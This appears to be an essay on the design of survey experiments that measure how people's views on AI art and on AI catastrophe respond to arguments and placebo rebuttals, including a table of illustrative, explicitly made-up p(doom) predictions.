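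The first two effects are each about a quarter of a standard deviation, more than twice what Coppock expects from an op-ed or an advertisement. Many people had no firm view, since 45% neither supported nor opposed developing these generators.

Brewer and colleagues interpret the small effect of the *New York Times* tweet as consistent with competing frames canceling out, but the evidence for that is thin. The true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.26 to +0.10, a range that includes the effect of the CNN tweet. The *Times* tweet also described a dispute over whether someone had cheated in a competition at the Colorado State Fair, rather than combining the other messages. A reader could find that dispute interesting without learning anything about whether AI art is good or bad. To test for cancellation, the researchers would have had to show some people both the founder's tweet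 and the artist's.

The CNN tweet's near-zero effect doesn't show that its readers ignored the content, because the comparison group had also learned much of what it reported. The tweet said that AI companies had used artists' work. If readers followed the content, they should have become more likely to agree that image generators steal artists' styles. The tweet's effect was 0.01 points on a scale combining that belief with the belief that AI will take artists' jobs. But every participant, including those in the comparison group, read before answering that the generators use existing images from the internet.

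### A design for arguments about AI catastrophe

AI Impacts did not randomly assign its counterarguments, and none of its readers saw a reply that gave no reasons. A better experiment could randomly assign readers to a real or a placebo rebuttal of AI Impacts' four-step argument about competent AI agents. The real rebuttal would attack only step 3, which is about gaining power, by explaining that competence is only one form of power. The placebo would also deny step 3, at the same length and in the same tone, but give no real reason. It might repeat in several ways that AI systems will not gain power because people will stay in control.

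Specialists who fear AI catastrophe and specialists who don't would first rate both replies. The researchers would go ahead only if both groups agreed that the real reply is a relevant objection and the placebo has no substance.

Researchers would then randomly assign people to six groups. Both replies would have to restate step 3 so that people who read a reply first could understand it. The table uses made-up numbers to show what average p(doom) might be under each explanation. The right-hand column assumes that people give slightly more weight to whatever they read last.

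| Texts, in order | If readers track content | If readers follow direction |
|---|---|---|
| Two unrelated texts | 15% | 15% |
| The argument and an unrelated text | 20% | 20% |
| The argument, then the real rebuttal | 16% | 14% |
| The real rebuttal, then the argument | 16% | 16% |
| The argument, then the placebo rebuttal | 20% | 14% |
| The placebo rebuttal, then the argument | 20% | 16% |

The explanations' predictions barely differ for people who read the real rebuttal, but differ by 4 to 6 points for people who read the placebo. We therefore learn little from a study without a placebo. Actual results would probably fall between the predictions.

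After giving their p(doom), participants would say how likely each of the four steps is. If the real rebuttal reduces confidence in all four by a similar amount, rather than mainly in step 3, people have probably just become less worried in general.

Researchers should ask for p(doom) only once on the day of the reading. *Evaluating methods for examining the relative persuasiveness of policy arguments* reports that asking the same person again after each message makes the measured effects larger. Chong and Druckman's results also suggest that people who rate each message as they go may stick with the opinion they formed from the first one. A baseline question is still useful, but researchers could ask it in a separate survey a few weeks earlier, among questions on other subjects.

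That baseline would also reduce the number of readers the experiment needs. Without it, if people's estimates have a standard deviation of 25 points, researchers would need about 2,450 readers of each rebuttal to have an 80% chance of detecting a two-point difference between the two groups. If the earlier answers correlate with the later ones at 0.8, adjusting for them would reduce that to about 880.

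The experiment also needs a reversed version, in which people read an argument that AI will be safe and then a real or placebo rebuttal of one of its steps. Without it, the researchers couldn't tell whether people accept any reply or only reassuring ones. Hiscox's lopsided result on trade shows that one side can easily have an advantage that has little to do with its reasons.

A month later, participants would give their p(doom) again in a survey that looked unrelated, to help rule out politeness. If the real rebuttal still had a larger effect than the placebo, that would be good evidence that its reasons had changed what people believe. If the two effects were equal at first and both gone after a month, direction following and politeness would remain equally good explanations.

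If readers expected a serious objection to step 3 and found none, the placebo might even raise their estimates above the 20% that the argument produces alone. Neither direction following nor a wish to please the researchers would explain such an increase.
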